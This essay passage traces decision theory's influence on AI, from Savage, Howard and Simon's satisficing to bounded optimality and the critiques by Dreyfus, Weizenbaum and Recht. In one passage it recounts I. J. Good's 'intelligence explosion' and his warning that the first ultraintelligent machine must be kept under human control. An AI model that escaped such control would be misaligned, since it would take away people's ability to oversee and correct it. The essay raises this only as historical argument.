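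These sums also show which judgments matter. Drilling breaks even when the chance of oil is 30/200, or 15%. If the geologist hesitates between 20% and 40%, the company can decide to drill without settling the question, but if the geologist hesitates between 10% and 20%, it should think harder or pay for a survey. Perfect information is worth most when the decision is close. It is worth 25.5 when the chance of oil is 15% and 15 when the chance is 50%.

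The analyst must also ask how much a loss would hurt. A small company might refuse to risk 30 unless the chance of oil was at least 25%. If we give a utility of 1 to gaining 170 and 0 to losing 30, then doing nothing has a utility of 0.25 for this company. Drilling has an expected utility of only 0.2, so the company should not drill, although a larger company with the same geologist should. The calculation cannot reveal an option that nobody has listed, such as sharing the well with a partner.

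### How the template entered AI

Most early AI researchers worked with logic. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian trace the dominant idea of rationality to John McCarthy in 1958. Under this idea, an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This rule offers little help in deciding whether to drill a well that has a 20% chance of producing oil.

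Decision analysts wanted computers to do more of their work. In 1976 Howard, Matheson and three colleagues wrote a report on automated aids for decision analysis under a contract with DARPA, the US military's research agency (cited in *Influence Diagrams*). The influence diagram dates from the mid-1970s, according to Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). For the drilling decision, it would have a node each for whether there is oil, the survey result, the choice to drill and the profit. An arrow runs from the oil to the survey result because the oil affects it, and another runs from the survey result to the choice because the company sees the result first. Arrows also run from the oil and the choice to the profit. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of their original paper, presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process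 and a layperson can easily understand.

If we remove the choice and the profit, what remains is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain things depend on each other. Each node has a table with its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any full description of the situation:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

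Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, and without a diagram someone would have to supply a probability for almost every one. With a diagram in which each node has at most three "parents" (nodes with arrows into it), 160 probabilities are enough.

Similar diagrams go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to bring Bayesian networks into AI in the 1980s. A retrospective, *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, cites one of Pearl's early papers alongside Howard and Matheson's. The two lines of work were clearly connected, though that does not show that Pearl got the idea from the decision analysts.

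The link through Howard's students is firmer. Eric Horvitz wrote his doctoral thesis under Howard on making high-stakes decisions with little time to think. According to OR/MS Today, AI researchers at first considered the work of Horvitz and another student, David Heckerman, countercultural because it relied on probability rather than logic. In 1988 Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion surveyed the use of decision theory in expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's advice, and argued that AI and the decision sciences had common roots. Howard's policy iteration, a method for repeated decisions, also became part of the background to reinforcement learning. Horvitz wrote the tribute with three others, so it may give Howard's circle more credit than an outsider would.

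Programs that evaluate influence diagrams are subject to the limits that Savage saw. Russell and Subramanian use them as an example of "calculative rationality," meaning that the program eventually finds the choice that would have been best when it started calculating, but by then it may be too late. They conclude that no agent can maximize expected utility at every instant in any nontrivial environment, because calculation takes time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé 2023) argues that relying on expected utility confines AI systems to small worlds.

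### I. J. Good and the ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good is the most direct personal link between this tradition and the idea that AI could escape human control. Savage thanked him in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), based on a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, recommends maximizing expected utility.

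The paper also proposes encouraging people to give accurate probabilities by paying them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever then happens. A geologist who believes that the chance of oil is 20% and reports r has an expected score of 0.2 log r + 0.8 log(1 − r). This is highest when r = 0.2, so the geologist does best on average by reporting what they believe. Good, like the later decision analysts, wanted to get better judgments out of people.

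In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and warned that people would need to keep the first such machine under control.

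Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on *Rational Decisions*. It requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but that machine need not have consistent preferences or maximize anything. Someone could therefore reject the axioms and still expect an intelligence explosion. Good did apply expected utility to machines elsewhere. In 1971, as Russell and Subramanian recount, he defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected utility while counting the cost of deliberation, and discussed how a chess program might do this.

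### What happens to judgments without numbers

The historians' account suggests an objection to decision analysis, which is that it leaves out any concern the client cannot express as a probability or a utility. Suppose the oil company's owner feels uneasy because the site is next to an old burial ground. The analyst can lower the utility of drilling there, and Savage's theory allows this because consequences can include anything the person cares about. But the analyst must then ask how large a profit would make up for disturbing the graves. The owner may think this is the wrong question, but the completeness axiom requires the owner to rank any two options or be indifferent between them.

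Decision analysts can reply that the owner has to either drill or not drill. If she drills, she has decided that the profit outweighs the graves, whether or not she puts a number on it. Writing the number down lets her see what she is doing and change her mind. Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, insists that the process makes room for creativity as well as logical analysis, and that analysts' ethical responsibility grows with their influence.

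Howard's teaching suggests that he did not expect utilities to cover everything. In his course "The Ethical Analyst", students worked out a personal code. One of his rules was to avoid taking part in ethically objectionable activities. Someone who follows that rule excludes objectionable options before the analysis begins instead of giving them low utilities. Colleagues at Howard's consulting firm also came to accept, under pressure from a client, that finding the best option does not commit an organization to it, and that people first have to take part in the decision and settle their conflicts.

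Savage also admitted that his beliefs were vaguer than his postulates allow. The postulates imply that he could state the probability of a Democrat winning the next presidential election to any number of decimal places, and he could not. He considered assigning probabilities to his probabilities, but thought that those would need probabilities too, and so on without end. In the second edition, he mentioned that one might use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

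The analysts have a good answer to the claim that their axioms exclude judgment. They answer the worry about practice less well, because a hurried analyst can ask for numbers and ignore the client's doubts. Their reply also assumes that someone will review the recommendation and go back to the inputs if it seems wrong. A machine that acts directly on its calculations skips that step unless its designers build it in.

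## Herbert Simon's case: rational agents search and stop early

Decision analysts rely on the client to supply the options, probabilities and utilities. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, thought people facing a complicated choice usually can't supply them. In his account, a rational agent considers options as it finds them and stops at the first one that is good enough.

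In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) traced the idea to his 1934–5 study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The agencies' heads seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but they argued constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. Simon had learned from economics textbooks that they should move money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both, but nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved. The public works official thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation official thought of it as a place where adults helped children play. Each judged the spending by a smaller goal that they could observe.

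Simon later found the same thing among businesspeople. In 1958 he and a colleague reported on executives who had read the same description of a company in trouble. Those in sales and accounting mostly saw a sales problem, while those in manufacturing saw a problem of internal organization.

### A simpler model of choice

Simon wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) while he was a consultant to RAND. It sets out a model of choice for organisms with limited ability to compute. The Office of Naval Research and the Ford Foundation supported further work, and he published a longer version under the same title in 1955. The best-known attack on maximization therefore had much the same sponsors as maximization theory itself.

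Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people make the calculations of expected utility theory when a choice is at all complex. His own model requires much less calculation. The agent has an aspiration level and treats outcomes as satisfactory if they reach it and unsatisfactory if they don't. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon soon named this procedure satisficing.

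He compared it to the distinction in linear programming between finding a workable plan and finding the best one. In the earlier airlift example, the cheapest plan cost 47,000. A planner who would accept any cost up to 50,000 can add that limit to the other constraints and stop at the first plan that meets them all, without checking whether a cheaper one exists.

An agent can also have several aspiration levels. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work may have no rate of exchange between them. Simon's agent sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all, so it does not need the completeness axiom. The owner of the oil company in the previous section could demand a certain profit and a site that leaves the graves alone, without having to say what profit would make up for disturbing them. But if no site meets both demands, she has to keep searching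 or relax one of them, and she again faces the analyst's awkward question of how much profit would make up for disturbing the graves.

Simon expected an agent's aspiration level to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. The agent can also respond to scarcity by looking for options it had not considered. Simon once gave friends and students a problem in which one choice would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the choices he offered and tried to invent safer ones. Simon called this "crude empiricism", and it was not a proper experiment, but it shows people refusing to treat the list of options as fixed.

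### Selling a house

Simon's main example was a person selling a house who receives offers one after another and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. Suppose offers are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and each further offer costs the seller $2,000 in advertising and delay. What is the lowest offer the seller should accept?

If the seller has an offer of r, the next offer beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, by an average of (100 − r)/2 when it does. The expected gain from waiting for one more offer is the product of these, (100 − r)²/200. Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds the cost of 2. Gain and cost are equal when (100 − r)² = 400, which gives r = 80, so the seller should accept anything above 80.

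We can check this by working out what happens to a seller who turns down an offer and holds out for more than 80. One offer in five is high enough, so the seller needs five more on average, which cost 10. The price will average 90, which leaves 80. Other aspiration levels do worse:

| Aspiration level | Average number of offers | Average price | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
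| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

A satisficer who happens to want 80 does as well as the maximizer without knowing how the offers are distributed, but settling on 80 takes luck or experience. If offers run only from 0 to 60, a seller who insists on 80 will never sell, and the best minimum would be about 44.5. If offers run from 0 to 200, the same seller averages about 137 after costs, compared with about 172 for a seller who sets the best minimum.

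In an appendix to the 1955 article, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day when the seller knows the chances of every offer. It equals what the seller can expect to get by rejecting today's offer and choosing well from then on. He noted that the calculation requires "virtually complete information" about future offers. A seller without it would start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. In the weaker market, a seller who starts at 80 and comes down by 10 after every five offers will have reached 50 by the sixteenth offer, and will probably sell soon after that. Lacking the information is expensive, since the search has cost 30 by then, but the seller has not had to estimate any probabilities.

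Used-car dealers behave much like this. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of research since Simon's article, describes a study of online car sales in which virtually all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot could therefore have different prices if one had been there longer. Dealers held their prices for less time in densely populated areas with many competitors, where they could learn sooner that a price was too high. A standard economic model that assumes the market is in equilibrium fitted the average price and the spread of prices well, but it did not predict how a dealer changed the price of a particular car. Maximization can thus be a good approximation for a whole market even if none of the sellers are maximizing.

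It can also be hard to tell a satisficer from a maximizer by watching one agent. The maximizing seller above also follows an acceptance rule, and differs from the satisficer only in how it arrived at 80. Artinger and colleagues report that people who can learn from experience come close to the best stopping rule. They think satisficing is usually inferior when the odds are known, but can beat more complex methods when nobody can list the possible outcomes or the calculation is too long to finish.

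### Simple rules in a suitable environment

In his second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how little an organism needs to know to survive. He imagined a creature whose only goal is to eat. It wanders until it sees food, goes to it, eats, and rests until it is hungry again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one place in 10,000 has food and that the creature sees 1,000 new places at every step. Its chance of spotting food is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, per step. If it can take 100 steps before starving, it will fail in only about one search in 22,000. A creature that follows the same rule but sees only 100 new places per step will fail 37% of the time. Neither creature has a utility function or beliefs about probability. The rule works for the first creature because food is common enough, given how far it can see and how long it can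 go without eating.

Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon himself saw a resemblance to the simple robots built by Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist. Miłkowski also points to Simon's later example of an ant, which uses its surroundings to find its way more easily. An observer who ignored the surroundings could easily credit the ant with more intelligence than it has.

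But the creature's life is much simpler than a city official's. It has only one need, and its actions today don't affect its chances tomorrow. Simon shows that an agent can do well without maximizing in some environments, but he doesn't establish how common those environments are.

### From administration to computer programs

RAND also gave Simon the collaborators who helped him turn these ideas into software. He met Allen Newell there in 1952, when Newell was studying how teams worked together in a simulated air-defense center. With Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, they wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955–6, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

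A program that tried every sequence of logical steps would eventually find any proof that exists, but it could take longer than anyone would wait. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, the Logic Theorist, worked backward from the theorem toward statements it already had, and skipped unpromising lines using rules of thumb, which they called heuristics. It ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer and proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

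Heuristics matter because they reduce the number of sequences a program has to examine. If a problem takes eight steps and there are ten possible moves at each, there are 100 million sequences. A heuristic that keeps only the two most promising moves at each step leaves 256. But the heuristic may discard the only move that leads to a solution, and the program will then fail even though a solution exists.

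Their next major program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present situation with the goal and picked an action that would reduce the difference. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a subgoal. Someone who wants to get to another city can take a train, so getting to the station becomes a subgoal. The officials in Milwaukee had also replaced an unworkable goal with smaller, workable ones. The trio wrote a chess program on similar principles.

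In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that people solve problems by searching a tiny part of an immense space, guided by heuristics, and stopping when they find a satisfactory answer. He considered the evidence for this extensive, though most of it came from puzzles simple enough to study in a laboratory. In his theory, choice depends on the search procedure as well as the situation, so two agents with the same goals and information can choose differently if they search in a different order.

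### Was Simon a Cold War rationalist?

Erickson and colleagues include Simon among their Cold War rationalists because, although he rejected optimal choice, he still looked for procedures he could write down as rules. A good deal of evidence supports them. Weintraub, drawing on their book, recounts that Simon worked with Project SCOOP and on a contract from Cowles and RAND at the same time. Simon was also on the Carnegie team that wrote rules for a paint factory, meant to replace the managers' informal judgment. In his Nobel lecture he admitted that he had helped make economics mathematical and said he would be unhappy to go back.

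Simon's procedure is also closer to Markov's definition of an algorithm than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are, because it can produce a choice. It still doesn't meet the definition, because Simon said it might find no satisfactory option, or several.

Others see him mainly as a critic. *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) calls his program revolutionary because it went beyond small worlds to study how people decide when they cannot know the odds. Artinger and colleagues contrast him with later psychologists who cataloged departures from expected utility theory but kept the theory as their standard of rationality. Gerd Gigerenzer, one of Artinger's two coauthors, built his research program on Simon's work, so he has some stake in presenting Simon as a revolutionary.

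The two readings are compatible because Simon gave up maximization, which concerns his admirers, but kept the rules, which concern the historians. He recognized that people must frame a problem before they can solve it, and that they have a lot of freedom in how they frame it. Savage had left the equivalent step to judgment and experience, but Simon treated it as another process to investigate. In 1978 he reported that psychologists were putting considerable effort into studying how people first represent a new problem. Simon was therefore closer than Savage to the historians' description on whether judgment lies outside the rules.

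### How maximization came back

Economists soon found ways to turn Simon's ideas back into maximization. In George Stigler's 1961 analysis, someone looking for a used car should keep searching until the cost of another look equals the expected gain. The same reasoning gave 80 for the house. Simon acknowledged that he had shown the equivalence himself, but he thought it made the agent's problem harder, because the agent now also has to work out the costs and benefits of searching.

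For the paint factory, the team assumed that every cost followed a quadratic formula. This made the best production rule easy to compute and meant that the rule needed only the average forecast of sales. Simon considered the rule an optimal answer to a simplified problem and at best a satisfactory answer to the real one. His colleague John Muth instead took the case as a model of perfect rationality, and proposed that people's expectations generally match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He complained that economists' models "do not assume enough rationality".

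I. J. Good's "type II" rationality applies the same reasoning to thinking that Stigler applied to shopping. An agent should think about a decision for as long as further thought is worth the time and effort. But deciding how long to think also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian point out that this second problem is often harder than the original one, so an agent that tried to solve it perfectly could be worse off than one that simply acted.

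They avoid this by asking which program the agent should run instead of which thoughts it should have. Let M be a machine and L the finite set of programs it can run. The designer has a list of environments E₁, E₂ and so on that the machine might face, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and a utility function U. If hᵢ is the history that results when program l runs on M in environment Eᵢ, the value of the program is

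V(l) = p₁U(h₁) + p₂U(h₂) + …

An agent is bounded-optimal if no program in L has a higher value than its own. Some program in L always has the highest value, so a bounded-optimal agent always exists. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, must do at least as well as any possible way of responding to what it observes, including responses that no program on M could produce in time.

One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three procedures for choosing an action:

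| Procedure | Time needed | Quality of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the machine must act after exactly eight seconds, the best program runs the slow procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, and missing it is worth nothing, the medium procedure is better. The slow one finishes in time with probability 0.3 and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the medium one finishes in time with probability 0.5 and is worth 0.25. Running the fast procedure and then the medium one is also worth 0.25, and no other sequence does better. The program's designer can do this calculation beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to.

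The utility function here is part of the designer's problem, and the program need not contain it. A bounded-optimal agent might be a short list of rules that calculates no utilities, and it might even satisfice. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that tries longer and longer procedures, and in some settings its designer must give it an aspiration level that determines when it stops.

### Whether bounded optimality answers Simon

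Russell and Subramanian think that Simon's satisficing models described real agents well but gave no general guidance on how to design them. Their definition provides that guidance. It also meets Simon's objection about computation, because it doesn't require an agent to do calculations it has no time for.

Simon's objection about knowledge remains. To find the best program, the designer must know which environments the agent will face, how likely each one is, and how much every possible history is worth. In the house example, a designer who knows that offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 can build a very simple seller that accepts anything above 80, but without that knowledge the designer can't tell which simple seller is best. The designer also needs a single scale of value, which Simon thought people often lack. And because even a small computer can run an enormous number of programs,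 designers will themselves have to search for a while and settle for one that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian proved optimality only for agents with very simple designs.

So bounded optimality restores maximization as a standard for the agent's designer. Simon had partly accepted such a move in 1955, when he wrote that we usually need a broader criterion that covers two procedures to say which is more rational. But he denied that an agent generally has the information to apply that criterion to itself.

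Psychologists have since applied similar ideas to people. In resource-rational analysis, which *Rationality as Relevance Realization* (Riedl 2022) associates with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, the best way to decide depends partly on how much time and effort thinking takes. Suppose someone must choose between two options, one worth 10 and the other nothing, and each moment of reflection points to the better one 70% of the time. Choosing after one moment is worth 7 on average. Following the majority of three is worth 7.84, because the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each moment takes time and effort worth 0.5, the person should stop after one, which leaves 6.5 instead of 6.34. If each takes only 0.1, three moments are better than one. A choice that looks careless may therefore be the best use of limited time.

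This can explain behavior that would be a mistake under expected utility theory, but only if researchers measure the cost of thinking separately. If they choose the cost after seeing what someone did, they can make almost any hasty decision look optimal. Riedl supports the approach but argues that it also faces the problem of large worlds, because an agent has to work out what is relevant before it can weigh the costs and benefits of thinking about it.

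## The critics of computing: calculation cannot stand in for judgment

In 1961 Simon wrote that research on heuristics was beginning to remove the mystery from "intuition" and "judgment". The critics of computing disagreed, making two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that computers cannot do what people do when they judge. The second is that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, even if the computers would decide well. A new machine can refute the first claim, but the second is mostly a moral one.

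### Horkheimer on means and ends

The German philosopher Max Horkheimer published *Eclipse of Reason* in 1947, three years after *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book criticized modern reason in general, not computers. As *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* explains, he distinguished objective reason, with which people ask what goals they ought to have, from subjective reason, with which they consider "the adequacy of procedures for purposes more or less taken for granted". Other writers call the second kind instrumental reason. Horkheimer thought finding means to given goals had become the essential work of reason.

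Expected utility theory closely fits this description because it takes the agent's preferences as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could reply that they never offered a theory of goals, so Horkheimer's complaint applies only to people who treat such a theory as the whole of rationality. Horkheimer also said that reason used to mean grasping "eternal ideas" that could serve as goals, but this doesn't much help people who disagree about what those ideas are.

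The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who took up Horkheimer's argument in the 1970s, gave a grim example. According to the summary in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed using landmines on a large scale instead. They had accepted the military's goal and were arguing only about the means.

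### Dreyfus at RAND

The best-known early argument that computers cannot judge came from RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's work on AI. In the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver kept them trying to make gold for centuries. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem, but in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves.

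Dreyfus based much of his argument on a record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and then works through possible moves one at a time. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He suggested that the player is vaguely aware of the whole board, and that this awareness makes one part of it look promising. A defender of Simon could say the player had searched quickly and unconsciously, but Dreyfus answered that someone who could do that would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting.

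Dreyfus thought the difficulty was worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner. A program that checks every fact of this kind will never finish, and a program with a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that matters. If a further program chooses the relevant facts, it needs its own way of telling what is relevant, and so on without end. This is Savage's problem of choosing a small world. Savage left the choice to judgment, and Dreyfus argued that a digital computer could not make that choice.

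Meaning in language seemed circular to him, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that had to settle each meaning before using it therefore could not begin.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Good |
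| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, proofs that an algorithm can find | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in mathematics that no algorithm can decide | Slight |
| Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | None |

He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. He thought progress in the non-formal area would need a different sort of machine, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had wondered about a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

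The AI researchers took Dreyfus's criticism badly. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply by Seymour Papert of MIT, includes a chapter called "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his programs' difficulties.

### What computers went on to do

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's ten-year forecast, but wrong that "the boundary is near" and that there would always be games that people can win and machines cannot. In the teaching slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) checked the four fields whose difficulties Dreyfus had surveyed: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. He found that neural networks outperformed people in all except problem solving.

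That exception did not last long. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes 372 results that OpenAI released at once on October 6. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

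These proofs are strong evidence against Dreyfus's view. A computer can check a proof by following rules, but no rule tells a mathematician which construction to try, and Dreyfus thought that this choice needed human intuition. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction, so it does not seem to be just a more patient use of an old method. Simon's forecast about an important theorem came true, though decades late.

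Yet the way machines gained these abilities partly supports Dreyfus's view of skill. He attacked programs whose programmers wrote the rules and chose the categories. In later work, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus contrasted this school of AI with another that simulated networks of neurons and took learning, rather than problem solving, as its model of intelligence. Today's leading systems descend from the second school. Their designers write the training procedure, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers to improve the outputs. Nobody gives a language model a list of the facts that may be relevant to a sentence. The model also avoids Dreyfus's circle, because it starts with a rough representation of every word and repeatedly adjusts each one in light of the others, so no word's meaning has to be settled before work on the next can begin.

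These networks run on ordinary digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about the hardware. One of his own examples helps explain how this is possible. When a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, a computer can solve the equations for the process step by step, although the chemicals themselves go through no such steps. Similarly, a network's arithmetic follows exact rules, but they are not rules of grammar or chess. Dreyfus's claim that skill need not consist of rules about the task has held up much better than his claim about what digital machines could do. This doesn't mean that a network's skill works like a person's.

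Some skeptics respond to each AI success by naming something else that AI cannot do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game". *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, makes a version of the claim that is harder to refute. Smith uses "reckoning" for the calculation at which computers excel, and he includes machine learning in it. "Judgment", in his sense, requires ethical commitment and caring about the world itself rather than one's representation of it, not just weighing a case without a rule. A program that read scans more accurately than any doctor would still lack judgment in this sense if it did not care whether the patient lived.

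Proofs do not refute Smith, since a system could prove a theorem without caring about anything. It is hard to say what would, because even if a machine behaved in every way as though it cared, a follower of Smith could still call that reckoning. Further progress in AI is therefore unlikely to refute his claim, but the claim also gives little guidance on what machines will be able to do.

### ELIZA and the decisions Weizenbaum would withhold

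Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the client's remarks into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how the program scanned a sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule for that word. In "I think everybody laughs at me", it would find both "I" and "everybody". "Everybody" ranked higher because people who use the word usually have someone specific in mind, so ELIZA could ask who in particular they meant. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

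Joseph Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with his program ELIZA and confided in it as if it were a person. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he connected this to a broader habit of equating rationality with calculation. He borrowed from Horkheimer, Dreyfus and Hannah Arendt, who had written that American policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". Erickson and colleagues later drew on Weizenbaum for their history of Cold War rationality.

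Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, in the sense that they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways, but that they "ought not be given such tasks". They might even reach correct decisions, but on grounds no human being should accept. *What computers shouldn't do*, from the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks he would withhold from computers.

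Weizenbaum's comparison with coins makes his point clearer. If a judge tossed a coin and happened to decide a case correctly, the losing side would still have grounds for complaint, because the toss had nothing to do with the case. Weizenbaum also wrote that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". He seems to have meant that a procedure can decide by working toward a goal someone has already set, but choosing involves taking responsibility for the goal.

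### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who had founded the logical approach to AI, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum answered it point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He called it indecent that McCarthy had traced the book's positions to "new left" politics and quarrels over appointments at MIT. McCarthy had also misread the book as claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, although Weizenbaum had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. Other reviewers noticed that his main argument was moral. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) says the book is about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

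McCarthy's better objections concern how to apply Weizenbaum's view. He pointed out that if nobody should do a task, it doesn't matter that a computer could, and Weizenbaum agreed. If someone should do the task, we need a reason to exclude the machine. McCarthy saw no objection to computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that he feared patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects.

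Weizenbaum supported this prediction about patients mainly with an analogy to surgeons, many of whom, he thought, come to see everyone as an object. His own observations of ELIZA suggest a different danger. The people who confided in the program mistook it for something that understood them, and they do not seem to have felt like objects.

Weizenbaum wrote that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. McCarthy also found this "menacing" and thought it would take a priesthood to apply it to a particular case. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts on moral questions. But two people can both be sure of themselves and disagree about whether a computer should sentence criminals, and Weizenbaum's reply gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years later, found its argument sweeping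 and contradictory.

### Why better machines do not settle the moral question

Weizenbaum objected in 1972 that if nobody is responsible for a machine's output, there is no basis for challenging it. This objection would still apply to a program whose criminal sentences matched those of a panel of experienced judges more often than any single judge's did, because it concerns what a court owes a defendant rather than the program's accuracy.

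The new mathematics shows why an independent check matters. The day after OpenAI released its 372 results, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI. Mathematicians could still be fairly sure that the theorem was true because the proof had a Lean certificate, which is valid regardless of how the machine found the proof. A prison sentence has no such certificate, and a defendant who wants to appeal needs to know the reasons for the sentence.

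Parts of Weizenbaum's case depend more on the facts. He argued that a computer's intelligence would always be "alien" to some human concerns, because it could never learn from experience as a human does. Systems trained on vast amounts of human writing have probably learned more about those concerns than he expected. The objection about responsibility would also be weaker if a program gave reasons that a court could examine and a named official had to answer for the result. The belief that people owe it to each other to make some decisions themselves would remain, and AI's record in mathematics gives us no reason to accept or reject it.

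### Recht's test and Kun's objection

Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, is more specific about where calculation belongs. In *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026), he traces what he calls mathematical rationality through optimization, game theory, randomized experiments and statistical prediction. Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, sees Weizenbaum's influence throughout the book. That influence is plain in a line quoted by Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*: "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." But Recht does not reject formal methods. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a friendly review from an outlet with ties to him, describes his target as a useful tool that people have applied too widely.

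According to Recht's test, as Kun (2026) summarizes it, mathematical rationality works when the goal is unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, we can express the problem as optimization, and the people affected agree that a mathematical answer is good enough. Other problems call for moral values and an expert's less formal knowledge, and people should keep the power to change the rules.

One of Recht's cases is an early attempt to find the cheapest adequate diet for an American. The resulting diet cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. The calculation met its goal because cost and nutrients are easy to measure, but the goal left out taste, so few people would want to live on this diet.

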